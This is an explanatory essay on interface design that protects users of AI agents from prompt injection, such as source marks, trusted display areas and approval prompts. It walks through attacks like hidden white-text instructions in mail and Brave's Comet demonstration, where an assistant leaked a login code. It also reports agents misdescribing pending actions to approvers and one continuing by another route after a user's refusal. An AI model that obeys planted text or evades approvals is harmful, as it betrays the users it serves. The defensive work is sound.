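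### What the bookkeeper should be able to see

The screen should show the user's instructions in a region that contains only what she typed. A second region should list the outside material the agent has read.

Pasted text is a difficult case, and browsers have a similar problem. In *The Line of Death* (2017), the Chrome engineer Eric Lawrence describes how text dropped into the address bar can stay there without the user pressing Enter. It looks as if the user typed it, and a malicious page can then change its content so that the browser seems to have gone to that address. A supplier's paragraph pasted into the bookkeeper's request box would also look like her own words, so the box should put a border around pasted text and mark its source until she adopts the text as her instruction.

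Each passage in the second region needs its own source mark. The mark should give the channel and what the text may do, for example "supplier mail, information only". It should not be just "safe" or "trusted", because software can rarely verify that.

WebMCP is a draft web standard that lets a page offer tools directly to an agent. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype in which the browser computes a green, yellow or red label for each tool. Green means that the tool has a verified origin and has behaved as it declared. The labels mostly steer software, and the browser consults the user only at red. But an advertising script that a site loads runs under the site's own origin, and the browser issues a valid credential to any script that registers a tool, so the advertiser's tool passes the origin check. Someone who took green to mean "safe" would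 be wrong, even though the browser had measured everything correctly. A less striking label, such as "Tool offered by this page", would be accurate.

Answers need marks too, because outside text influences them. The bookkeeper should see "from 9 supplier mails" under the total and "from your address book" beside the recipient. The software can show marks this precise only if it has traced each part of the outgoing mail separately. If one model reads everything and writes the whole mail, the mark can show only that the model wrote it after reading nine outside mails. Marks based on the model's own account of its sources would be unreliable, because a hijacked model could name the address book as the source of the swindler's address.

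A useful check falls between those two cases. When the model attributes an amount to the fourth mail, ordinary software can search that mail for the amount. A match shows that the amount appears there, but not that the model took it from there, so the mark should read "also appears in mail 4".

Whenever the assistant uses a stored memory, it should show where the memory came from. In April, the bookkeeper should see "auditor's address, from a supplier's mail of 12 March, never confirmed by you" instead of a bare address among her preferences. She can then delete the entry, which would be hard if she saw only its effects.

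She also needs a standing list of what the agent has read and what it may do. It is easy to lose track of the permissions, since every click on "always allow" adds to them. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products and concluded that none had a session-level view of the permissions a user had accumulated, though elsewhere in the paper they write that "few" did. They found that most of the products let permissions grow during a session but not shrink. They counted only two that supported narrowing them, OpenClaw and the administrator settings in the programming tool Cursor. By Yee's revocability principle, each permission on the list should have a control that removes it.

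The last element is a visible change when outside text first enters the session, since from then on whoever wrote that text may influence whatever the model writes. A status line could change from "no outside text" to "has read outside mail", and the window border could change with it. Both must stay changed when the mail scrolls out of view or the software shortens the conversation to save space, because the influence may remain in the model's notes and plans. Only a new session that inherits nothing from the old one should reset them.

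### A border that the contents cannot draw

These marks are useless if a supplier can draw them, so they have to appear in a *trusted display area*, a part of the screen where only the system can draw.

Browsers have the best-known example. The Register's *Chrome dev explains how modern browsers make secure UI just about impossible* (2017) summarises Lawrence's "line of death", which separates the parts of a window that the browser controls, such as the area around the address bar, from the page below. Lawrence writes of the page, "Nothing in this area is to be believed." An attacker can draw a padlock there, a password box, or a picture of a browser window with an address bar.

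That last trick is called a picture-in-picture attack. Line of Trust's *Systematization and Project Roadmap*, a student project, points out that it works best in full-screen mode, when the real browser frame is hidden and the user may forget that there shouldn't be an address bar. Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI* therefore asks developers to put trustworthy controls above the line, or at least make them overlap it or anchor them to it. A page can't draw across the line, so a panel that crosses it must belong to the browser.

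Browsers have a long record of failures here as well. *Trusted paths for browsers* (2005) showed that malicious servers could still impersonate honest ones, nine years after Felten and colleagues first demonstrated the attack. The servers could even forge the signs of an encrypted connection and the contents of the certificate meant to identify the site.

An attacker can control some of the text even above the line. Lawrence classes the path, the part of a web address after the site's name, as entirely untrustworthy because the site's owner chooses it and can put a payment company's name there. Source marks have the same weakness. If the mark on an email includes the sender's display name, an attacker can choose "Your Auditor" and so write part of the trusted mark. File names, calendar titles and subject lines are equally easy to choose. Designers should build marks from facts the software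 has established, and show any name an outsider chose as a quotation, cut to a fixed length and introduced with words such as "calls itself".

Qubes OS, a security-focused operating system, shows the boundary on every window. It runs applications in isolated compartments called qubes, and the user gives each one a name and a colour. Qubes OS's *Screenshots* shows a word processor running in a blue qube called "work" and casual browsing in a red one called "untrusted". A trusted window manager outside all the qubes draws a coloured frame around each window and writes the qube's name in the title bar. An application controls what is inside its window but not the frame.

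Menus and tooltips have no title bar, so the trusted software in Qubes OS draws a two-pixel coloured frame just inside their edges (*GUI virtualization*). An assistant also has small elements, such as suggested replies, notifications and previews, and a designer who marks only the main window leaves them unmarked.

An application with a red frame can still draw a picture of a blue window inside it. According to the Qubes OS project, this is hard to do well because the application has no information about the exact style of the user's windows. A user who is unsure can try dragging the suspicious window to an empty part of the desktop, since a picture of a window can't leave the red frame. The window manager also never lets a qube take over the whole screen.

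The frame itself must withstand attack, but Qubes OS's *QSB-073* (2021) reports a flaw that let a malicious application push some sides of its coloured frame off the screen. Programs can set a flag on menus that tells the window manager not to reposition them. If an application set this flag just before its window appeared, some window managers moved or resized the window themselves. Qubes checked every move that an application requested, but not the moves that the window manager started. The application could not hide all four sides of the frame, because another rule stopped such a window from covering more than 90 per cent of the screen.

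The repair checks the window's position after every move, whatever caused it, and pushes the window back if the position is illegal. An illegal position can therefore exist briefly. For an assistant, the software has to draw the mark correctly and also check that it is still on the screen and that nothing covers it.

Assistants create a problem that browsers didn't have. Many sit in a sidebar that belongs to the browser, above the line of death, but the text inside comes from a model that has read the page. After reading the ninth mail, the model might write "Recipient verified by your system" with a green tick, in the panel where the bookkeeper expects the system's own notices. The boundary therefore has to run through the assistant's panel. The software should treat the model's answers as content, confine them to a frame, and block any symbol, colour or layout in that frame that it reserves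 for its own marks.

Sometimes the user needs to be certain she is looking at the real system. Operating systems solve this for passwords with a *secure attention key*, a key combination that the core of the system detects before any program can react to it. The system suspends whatever is running, including any program imitating the login screen, and then starts the real login. An assistant could reserve a key combination, or a gesture on a phone, that always opens the standing list. The bookkeeper wouldn't have to judge whether a panel looked authentic, because neither a web page nor the model could have opened it in response to that key. But this works only when she thinks to use it, so it can supplement the permanent marks but not replace them.

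### Scrolling, copying and small screens

A mark at the top of a long email scrolls out of view before the reader reaches the bottom, where the attacker put the note about the audit. So the mark should run the full length of the passage, for instance as a striped margin with the source's name repeated on every screenful. If the assistant quotes a sentence from the email in its answer, it should mark that sentence the same way.

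Copying is harder because the copied text can lose its label. If the bookkeeper copies an address from the ninth mail into her request, it arrives without a frame. Within a single application, the software can store the label with the copied text and restore it on pasting. When text arrives from another program with no label, the application should mark it "pasted, source unknown" instead of treating it as hers.

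To move text between compartments in Qubes, the user presses one special key combination to copy and another to paste, and only the user can start either step. Other compartments can't read the shared clipboard, so the text is protected on its way. Once pasted, however, it appears in the frame of its new compartment, and nothing on the screen shows that it came from a red one. An assistant has to keep that origin visible, because the origin of a sentence matters more to an assistant after the paste than before.

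A phone doesn't have room for two regions and a permanent list, so the designer can shorten the marks to a symbol and one word and put the rest behind a tap. The status line has to stay, though, and the agent shouldn't work in full-screen mode, because untrusted content could then imitate the status line, as in a picture-in-picture attack. If the screen is too small to show both the proposed recipient and its source, they should appear one after the other before the agent acts, because the swindler relies on the user not seeing the source.

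Colour alone can't mark the boundary. Colour-blind people most often confuse red and green, which are the two extremes of a green, yellow and red scheme. Qubes colours the window's frame and also puts the compartment's name in the title bar. An assistant should likewise combine colour with a word and a shape, and should expose the word to screen readers, so that a blind bookkeeper hears "supplier mail" before she hears the supplier's sentence. The trusted software has to supply that spoken label too. Otherwise a mail could begin with the words "typed by you", and she could mistake them for a real label.

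### Text that only the model reads

The model often reads text that the bookkeeper cannot see. Most of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected were invisible to human visitors.

*Agentic Browser Security*, published in August 2025 by Chaikin and Sahib of the browser company Brave's security team, describes an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in assistant. When a user asked for a summary, Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request. An attacker could hide instructions on the page in white text on a white background, or in a comment in the page's code, which browsers don't display. In the demonstration, the instructions were behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. After the user clicked the summary button once, Comet collected the user's email address and a one-time login code from other sites where the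 user had an account, and posted both as a reply for the attacker to read.

Perplexity's first fix, two days after the report, was incomplete. A later one appeared to work, but Brave afterwards added a note that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. Brave was building a competing assistant at the time, so its general comments on rivals deserve some caution, but the demonstration is specific enough not to depend on them.

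Unlike white text, a spoiler tag lets anybody click to read the instructions, but a person who has asked for a summary has little reason to. Three kinds of outside text matter for the display: text on the screen, text that appears only after a click, and text that never appears. Mail has plenty of the last two, such as folded quotes from earlier messages, image descriptions, and properties stored inside a PDF.

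The way a developer presents a page to a model also affects what the model receives. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes the main options, based on a year of running a commercial browser agent. Some agents look at screenshots. Others read the page's code, in which a single form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" can take more than 100 lines. Many use the accessibility tree, which reduces the same field to two short entries. Each version leaves out or adds different things. For example, the tree can list a button that a dialogue box covers on the screen, and the agent may click it even though a person couldn't.

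The remedy is to show the bookkeeper what the model read. For each step, the software keeps an exact copy of the text or image it sent to the model, and she can open that copy from the source mark. The copy has to show the version after conversion, because the original mail as displayed would hide the white text again. Each step needs its own copy because Vardanyan's agent compresses the older parts of its history to save space, so the input at the ninth step no longer contains everything the model read at the third.

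Few people will read nine mails a second time in plain text. The software can direct attention by comparing two sets. Let $M$ be the passages that the model received and $V$ the passages that appeared on the user's screen. The interesting ones are

$$H = M \setminus V$$

which is everything in $M$ that isn't in $V$. The view can open at $H$ and fold away the rest. In the ninth mail, if the swindler wrote the note in white, the bookkeeper would see an ordinary invoice with a line beneath it: "The assistant also read 61 words that this mail does not display." One click would show her the paragraph about the auditor's new address.

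Calculating $V$ is the hard part, because the software has to work out how the mail looked, including which letters were too pale or too small to read and which text fell outside the window. It will sometimes misclassify visible text as hidden, or miss text that was hidden. Most of the text in $H$ will be harmless, such as image descriptions for blind readers, so the notice should be factual, not alarming. The view must also show everything as plain text, with no working links or images. An image that loads from the attacker's server could reveal that somebody had opened the mail.

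An attacker can avoid the notice by writing the note in plain black text. $H$ is then empty, and only the ordinary source mark is left to warn the person. The view lets a person see everything the model reads, but they may still not look at it.

### The accounts screen, mail by mail

Suppose the assistant opens the supplier emails one at a time, a separate model extracts the amount from each, and ordinary code adds up the amounts. The bookkeeper's screen has five parts.

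| Part of the screen | After her request | After eight mails | After the ninth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her orders | The sentence she typed | The same | The same |
| Status line | No outside text | Has read 8 outside mails | Has read 9 outside mails |
| What it has read | Nothing | Eight entries, each marked "supplier mail, information only" | Nine such entries; the ninth also notes 61 undisplayed words |
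| What it may do | Read this week's supplier mail; send one mail to the auditor, without attachments | The same | The same |
| Draft | Recipient, "from your address book" | A subtotal, "from 8 supplier mails" | The total, "from 9 supplier mails" |

The biggest change on this screen comes with the first mail, when the status line changes. The hostile mail, which is the ninth, adds an entry that looks almost the same as the other eight, or exactly the same if the swindler hid nothing. This is correct, because the software has no information that the mail is hostile, only that it came through a supplier's channel. Pointing out the attacker would require a detector, so a designer can't promise that this kind of display will do it.

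It can show where the parts of an action came from. Suppose the firm uses the simpler assistant, in which one model reads all nine mails and writes the tool calls, and the model acts on the note. It proposes a second mail with the ledger attached. The software searches the mails and the address book for the recipient's address and marks it "appears in supplier mail 9, not in your address book". Below the address, it can print the auditor's real one and underline the one letter that differs. It marks the attachment "not in your request".

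The contract for this task allows one email and no attachment, so the software should refuse the call whether or not the bookkeeper is watching. It should still show her the refusal and name the email that the address came from. Otherwise the week's work looks normal, and she has no reason to phone the supplier before paying the ninth invoice.

### Why no product had trust labels

Wang and colleagues reviewed 59 research papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security add-ons, and sorted the ways people take part in an agent's security decisions into five categories. As of April 2026, none of the products or add-ons had trust labels for users, although eight papers, including CaMeL and FIDES, had proposed designs. Most of the 21 products did let users restrict what the agent could reach (16), approve individual actions (15) or write rules (14).

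The count of zero rests on a narrow definition. A product counted only if it let a person, or something a person had configured, attach trust labels to data, tools or agents, and if the system carried those labels along and used them in later decisions. A chat window that shows links to its sources would not qualify. Salesforce's agent platform labels data internally, but Wang and colleagues exclude it because users can't see the labels. They also exclude scanners that produce a one-off risk report before a user installs a tool. They relied on public documents, so they may have missed undisclosed features. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the material, then one of them coded the rest, with spot checks by the other. The count could be off by one or two products, but that would hardly change the overall finding.

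The big products mostly showed users where the agent was working and what it could do. In November 2025, OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, had a logged-out mode in which the agent started work without access to the user's accounts. On sensitive sites, a "Watch Mode" warned the user and paused the agent if the user switched to another tab. ChatGPT also required users to approve certain links before it opened them. When a user connected another app, ChatGPT showed what data the agent might reach and what could go wrong.

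These controls put part of Yee's visibility principle into practice by showing the user where the agent is and what it can reach. They also resemble Brave's advice after the Comet attack to keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing and make the difference obvious. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib claims that OpenAI implemented several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. But Watch Mode marks a whole site as sensitive, and the trust boundary often falls within a page, so the bookkeeper could watch the agent read a page without learning which sentences came from a stranger.

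Wang and colleagues conclude that the labels are missing because they don't match how people think. In their view, users readily judge whether a particular action is risky but don't naturally think of a data source or a tool as carrying trust. They reject effort as the explanation. If labelling were too much work, the designs that demand least of the user should have reached products first, but two such designs had not reached any product. One of the eight papers has people label only the inputs and the points where data leaves, while the system infers the rest, and CaMeL refuses by default when a label is missing.

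This is a guess about users drawn from the behaviour of companies, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no user studies. Other explanations fit just as well. The oldest of the eight papers appeared in September 2024, about a year and a half before the count, which is a short time for a new security architecture to reach a product. Labels that the system enforces can also make it much less useful, as CaMeL's poor results on web tasks showed, and a company might reject them for that reason without considering whether users understood them.

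The explanation also fits some designs better than others. In several of the eight papers, a person has to assign labels, sometimes from a *lattice*, a scheme that ranks data by both secrecy and reliability. A bookkeeper probably doesn't think in those terms. With the display in this section, however, the software computes the labels from its records, and she only reads phrases such as "from supplier mail 9", which she can understand without knowing any theory of information flow.

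Wang and colleagues propose similar "progressive" models, which would start with a plain division between trusted and untrusted sources and add finer distinctions as users gain experience. They haven't built one, so the proposal, like the explanation, is untested. In the accounts office, the plain division would mark all nine emails "untrusted" every week, even though eight of them would be fine. People might stop noticing the mark, and experiments would need to test whether they do.

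If people do judge actions more easily than sources, the display can describe what the agent is about to do instead of labeling the source. Rather than "Supplier mail 9 is untrusted", the same record can be shown to the bookkeeper as "This mail would go to an address that only supplier mail 9 contains."

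## Asking the user to approve an action

An *approval prompt* pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses an action it proposes. This is the most useful time to tell the bookkeeper that an address appears only in supplier mail 9, because she can still stop the outgoing mail.

The ledger mail doesn't need a prompt, though. The contract for her task allows one mail without an attachment, so the software can refuse the call by itself. It can also send the totals to the auditor's address in the address book without asking. A prompt is useful for actions that the contract neither clearly allows nor clearly forbids. Suppose the firm has changed auditors and the only address for the new one is in a mail from outside. The software can trace where the address came from but can't check whether it is genuine, while the bookkeeper can phone the new auditor and find out.

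*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, lists three common arrangements. The agent can ask before each consequential action, act first and show the user the result, or run freely until a sign of risk makes it stop. Checking the result afterward works when the user can undo the action, as with a draft or a file that has an earlier version saved. The user can't undo a sent email, so the designer of the accounts assistant has to decide which actions it should ask about first.

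### Asking about every action

The simplest rule is to ask the user to approve every action. In the accounts office, that means one prompt to search the mailbox, nine to open the mails, one to look up the auditor and one to send the totals. Only the last of these twelve actions sends anything out of the firm. Programmers see many more prompts. Wang and colleagues write that asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts, one for each file write, command and call to another service.

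Many users switch approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't give enough information for a real decision. Prompts often show a command instead of what it will do to the user's files. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

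A long record of approvals is also poor evidence of what the user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust. A product that turns a hundred approvals into a standing permission may therefore be basing it on habit or fatigue. Even a careful decision can be a bad basis for a rule. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test with simulated users in which a rule made from one decision could fail to fit a later case.

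### What five commercial agents do

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. Most come from research papers, so they are not the 21 products that Wang and colleagues counted. Most of the proposals try to reduce the user's work. Six let people write permissions in ordinary language, five predict permissions from the request or the situation, and one predicts them from the user's earlier decisions. According to Wang and colleagues, that last system is 85.1 per cent accurate, so it would get about nine wrong if it made 60 decisions a day. Only three proposals rely on the user to judge actions while the agent works.

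Michael and Roesner also tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They gave each agent access to a test mailbox or folder where the product allowed it, assigned it tasks under every available permission setting, and then tried to revoke the access.

In these products, users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely control. ChatGPT's chat mode prompted users about every action that needed permission, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without prompting the user. Codex had a clearly labelled switch for automatic review, off by default, but turning it on affected every tool in the session.

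With its "Needs approval" setting on, Claude's chatbot still created an email draft without asking the user. The software had marked the call as needing no approval, according to a technical log. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July 2026. An unsent draft does little harm, and Anthropic may have changed the behaviour since. But a user who chooses "Needs approval" will reasonably assume that nothing has happened if no prompt appears.

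Withdrawing permission was difficult too. A new Claude Cowork session started without the old file permissions, but a reopened session kept them, and the researchers found no control in the app to remove them. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

### Approving a plan

Approving a task's permissions at the start can spare the user many later decisions. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, can use a language model to infer the permissions a task needs from the user's request or the agent's plan. The user reviews the list and can edit it before it takes effect. If the agent later needs a permission it lacks, the screen shows only what is missing.

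For the accounts office, the list would have two lines: read this week's supplier mail, and send one mail to the auditor without attachments. The bookkeeper can check it in seconds because she has just typed the request. Wang and colleagues suggest that the software also look for gaps in the request while the user is still thinking about the task. If the address book lists two auditors, the assistant should ask which one she means before it opens any mail.

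As in plan-then-execute, the software should build the plan from her request alone. Otherwise her single approval could cover a step that came from the swindler. If outside text later leads the agent to add anything to the plan, the software should ask for her approval again.

Plan approval suits tasks whose steps are predictable. If the bookkeeper asks the assistant to deal with whatever the suppliers want, an accurate plan would be "reply to suppliers as needed", and approving it would barely restrict what the assistant does. *Let the Agent Do It?* also points out that agents can respect every permission and still do more than the task called for. For example, permission to send the auditor one email doesn't determine what the email should contain.

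### Asking only when an action crosses the boundary

The remaining choice is to let the software handle routine actions and ask the user about the rest. A simple rule can separate the two. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, coding agents can edit files in the user's project folders and read logs without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, partly because changing their own settings could give them more permissions. Submitting a computation always requires approval, even if the user has switched off prompts for routine commands.

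Trust labels allow a line that follows the origin of text. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES, which checks the labels on each consequential call. The agent asks a person only when a call breaks the policy, for instance because untrusted text may have influenced the decision to make it. If $v(\tau_i)$ is the number of such calls in the agent's run on task $i$, the total number of requests for approval is

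$$\text{load} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{completed tasks}} v(\tau_i)$$

The results below are for the model o3-mini on the AgentDojo tasks.

| Agent | Approvals over all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks when labels show a policy violation | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text from the planner | 18.8 | 50.1% |
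| Prudentia, whose planner also knows the policy | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia asks less often because its planner can predict which calls will need approval and try to avoid them. It has little advantage over FIDES here, but with the model o4-mini it needed about half as many approvals (19.2 against 36.8), while completing slightly fewer tasks. Michael and Roesner still class Prudentia as demanding for users, because a person has to decide whatever the policy can't. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the person would approve every request in a harmless task and stop every harmful call in an attack. No people took part, so the figures measure how often such an agent would ask, but not how well people would answer.

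Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a text instead of an action. If a harmless mail contains a list of ten jobs, the user can *endorse* the mail once, which changes its label to trusted, and the agent can then do all ten jobs without asking for ten approvals. This is risky because endorsement gives authority to everything in the mail. If the swindler had added an eleventh job, or hidden one in white text, the bookkeeper would have authorised that too. An endorsement prompt should therefore show the entire text that the model will receive, and a designer could limit the endorsement to the passage the user selects.

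Asking only at the boundary requires software that can tell what an action does. This is fairly easy for a mail tool, which has a recipient, a body and perhaps an attachment. It's much harder for an agent that writes its own computer commands. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, built a prototype that lets a command run without asking the user only if it can establish that the command is harmless. On 28,798 ordinary commands, it would have asked about 95.9 per cent, and it marked 87.0 per cent as impossible to inspect. Yet it let through 10.0 per cent of 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to misuse standard programs. All the commands it let through used programs on its list of trusted tools. A longer list would reduce the number of prompts but let more misuse through. A designer who wants few prompts should give the agent narrow tools with clear effects wherever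 the task allows.

### A permitted recipient and a forbidden file

Even when a tool is narrow, a request to use it can leave out what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example very close to the accounts office. An agent reconciles a firm's invoices, and the user allows it to send the outside auditor "summary totals only". Because of a planted instruction in a vendor's note, the agent fills a file called `report.csv` with the raw rows of the invoices. It then asks the user for permission to send the auditor this file.

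The user has permitted the tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so an approval prompt that shows all three correctly gives the user no reason to refuse. The problem is that the agent put the raw rows into the file in an earlier step. Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative* violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the proposed action with what came before. An email to the swindler's address is a *local* violation, which a reviewer can recognise from the call alone.

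Permission to write to someone doesn't cover everything the sender knows. Even if the auditor in this example is honest, the user allowed only a particular kind of information to go to that person, and the rows might include bank details or prices that the firm agreed to keep confidential.

The bookkeeper's contract allows no attachments, so it would block this mail. But if she had asked for the totals in a spreadsheet, the contract would have to allow an attachment, and the software could no longer block the mail based on its form. A standing rule to "always allow mail to the auditor" would make this worse by removing the pause in which she might have noticed the problem.

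### Four principles for the prompt

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases, the *Cumulative Consent Ledger*. Software outside the model records every tool call and which files were used to produce which others, without relying on the agent's account of what it did. Trust labels also depend on this kind of file lineage. Four principles determine what the user sees.

The screen begins with the user's restriction in her own words, so that she doesn't have to remember what she asked for. It then shows the exact action, with the tool, file and recipient taken from the software's record. If any of these change after she has looked, the software must check again. A single statement combines the action with the relevant history and describes the result. Each claim in that statement links to the recorded events behind it, and the screen shows where evidence is missing.

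For the bookkeeper, such a card might look like this:

```
You asked for:   "the totals in a spreadsheet, totals only"
Proposed action: send report.csv to the auditor
                 (address from your address book)
Result:          report.csv was built from the full rows of
                 9 supplier invoices. Sending it would give
                 those rows to the auditor.
Evidence:        steps 3 and 4  [open]
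Undo:            not possible after sending
                 [Refuse]   [Allow once]
```

The user has to compare the result line with her own words on the same card, because the line doesn't label the action a violation. The test prompts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* likewise describe an action without recommending approval. The line about undoing is based on *Let the Agent Do It?*, which proposes showing whether an action is recoverable and asking for stronger confirmation when it isn't.

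The card still depends on the software's record being right. If the software had failed to record the step that copied the raw rows, the result line might list the file's contents as totals, and the bookkeeper would have more reason to approve than if the card had no such line. The links help only if she opens them. Hossain and colleagues didn't test how people respond to a wrong summary, but they describe such a test as a necessary next study.

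### The Ledger study

Hossain and colleagues compared their screen with three other prompts in a study of 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one prompt, with 20 people per prompt. After two practice rounds, each made 12 decisions about actions an agent proposed in email, cloud documents or purchasing. Six of the proposals were harmless and six broke the user's restrictions. The study produced 960 decisions, with 120 on harmful proposals and 120 on harmless ones for each prompt.

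The *conventional* prompt gave a short description of the action. The *detailed* prompt added the exact arguments of the call. The *log* added the user's original restriction and a list of everything the agent had done, in chronological order. The Ledger contained the same facts as the log but arranged them according to the four principles.

| Prompt | Harmful proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Comprehension answers correct | Median decision time |
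|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Detailed | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The first column shows the *unsafe approval rate*, the share of harmful proposals that reviewers approve. Reviewers approved 66 harmful proposals with the conventional prompt, which was more than half, 39 with the log, and 29 with the Ledger. The log lists the same facts as the Ledger in chronological order, so most of the difference between the Ledger and the conventional prompt came from having more information.

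The evidence for the Ledger's arrangement is weaker. Ledger users approved 29 harmful proposals, while log users approved 39. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for task type and length, decision order, and differences between people and scenarios, the difference was −7.9 percentage points (95 per cent interval −19.7 to 3.8). The arrangement may therefore prevent many unsafe approvals, have no effect, or slightly increase them. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

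The Ledger saved an estimated 5.4 seconds per decision compared with the log, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds. But people rated both as much more work than the conventional prompt, with scores of 43 and 44 against 27 on a standard workload scale.

The study can't show which of the added facts helped most, because the log introduced the user's restriction and the agent's history together. The restriction alone might account for much of the improvement over the detailed prompt. If so, designers could get much of that improvement by quoting the user's stored request, which takes much less work than recording where every file came from. A fifth condition, with the restriction but no history, would have helped test this.

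People who used the Ledger also approved slightly fewer harmless actions, 85.8 per cent compared with 91.7 per cent for the conventional prompt. These extra refusals block legitimate work. They also mean that some of the drop in unsafe approvals might come from people refusing more often in general, but this can't explain most of it, since approvals of harmful actions fell by about 31 percentage points and approvals of harmless ones by about six.

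The Ledger made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 harmful proposals with the log and 7 of 30 with the Ledger. The numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, but Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too short for such a chain and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

They also tested the recording software without human participants. It compared each proposed action with the user's restrictions and labelled it "allowed", "violation" or, when its record was incomplete, "unknown". It recognised 107 of 120 violations (89.2 per cent). When the researchers removed the comparison with the user's restrictions, the software found 30 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases. General warnings about "sensitive" actions are therefore a poor substitute for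 checking each action against the user's restrictions.

When the software blocked every action it judged a violation or unknown, harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs for an agent running Llama-3.1-8B, and from 58 to 7 for one running Qwen3-8B. Each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. The volunteers saw different cases, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but these results support having software refuse clear violations without asking. People can then decide the unknown cases, provided the approval prompt states what evidence is missing. This matters when records are incomplete, because blocking every unknown case then reduced the completion of harmless tasks to 76.7 per cent.

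### Tying the approval to the action

A user's approval is useful only if the software then does what the user approved. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites practitioners' reports of agents that misdescribed a pending action to the person approving it. The agent should therefore not write the approval text. If the agent gives a reason for the action, the software can show it in a separate box marked as unverified.

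Their own design puts a gateway, a program on a separate computer, between the agent and anything consequential. The gateway converts each proposed call into a standard description of its effect, $\Delta$, which covers the tool and all its arguments. It draws the approval card from $\Delta$ and calculates a digest, a short fingerprint that for practical purposes is unique to that description:

$$h = \text{SHA-256}(\Delta)$$

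The user approves on her phone. The phone signs a message containing the digest $h$ with a passkey, a secret key that never reaches the agent. The gateway checks the signature and then carries out the stored $\Delta$, not a new call from the agent. If the agent changes one letter of the recipient's address, the digest changes and the old approval no longer matches. The approval also expires and works only once, so the agent can't use it to send the same mail twice.

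European payment rules already require something similar. The code a customer uses to confirm an online payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, the customer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid. An agent's action usually has more parts than a payment. For the bookkeeper's spreadsheet, the description should include a fingerprint of the file's contents as well as its name, because the contents can change while the name stays the same.

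Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software frameworks for running agents and were able to test eight for whether the executed action had to match the approved one. In four of those eight, the two could still differ. Designers who build on such a framework therefore can't assume that its approval function guarantees a match.

They also tested their card on 15 language models acting as automated approvers. The models caught 30 per cent of the attacks when they were given the agent's description and 98 per cent when they were given the card drawn from the action. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless actions that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The study included no human approvers, so the size of the improvement is little evidence of what a bookkeeper would do.

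In these tests, the separate phone had no measurable benefit over a card that trusted software drew on the agent's own computer. The phone would matter if an attacker had taken over that computer. Either way, the card needs a trusted display area, because the passkey signs the digest without showing the user which action it represents. The signature proves that the user's phone approved this exact action, but not that the user read the card.

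A refusal needs binding as well. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent then continued by another route, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. If the bookkeeper refuses to send `report.csv`, the assistant shouldn't be able to paste the same rows into the body of the email. The software can prevent this by recording the refused effect, here sending invoice rows to the auditor, as well as the refused call.

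### What sixty prompts a day would cost

Suppose an agent asks for approval 60 times a day, 230 days a year, which makes 13,800 prompts. With the median times from the Ledger study, the conventional prompt would take

$$13{,}800 \times 16.3 \text{ s} \approx 62 \text{ hours}$$

a year, and the Ledger

$$13{,}800 \times 33.2 \text{ s} \approx 127 \text{ hours}$$

The second figure is more than three working weeks. Both figures are rough. The volunteers were reading unfamiliar cases, and someone who knows the work would probably be faster. But a median doesn't reflect how long the slowest decisions take, and neither figure includes the time spent getting back to interrupted work.

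Someone willing to spend 62 hours a year could answer about 29 Ledger prompts a day. But even 29 careful decisions a day is a lot to expect, because people become less attentive to a signal they see often. At 60 prompts a day, people would probably click through a better card as quickly as a worse one.

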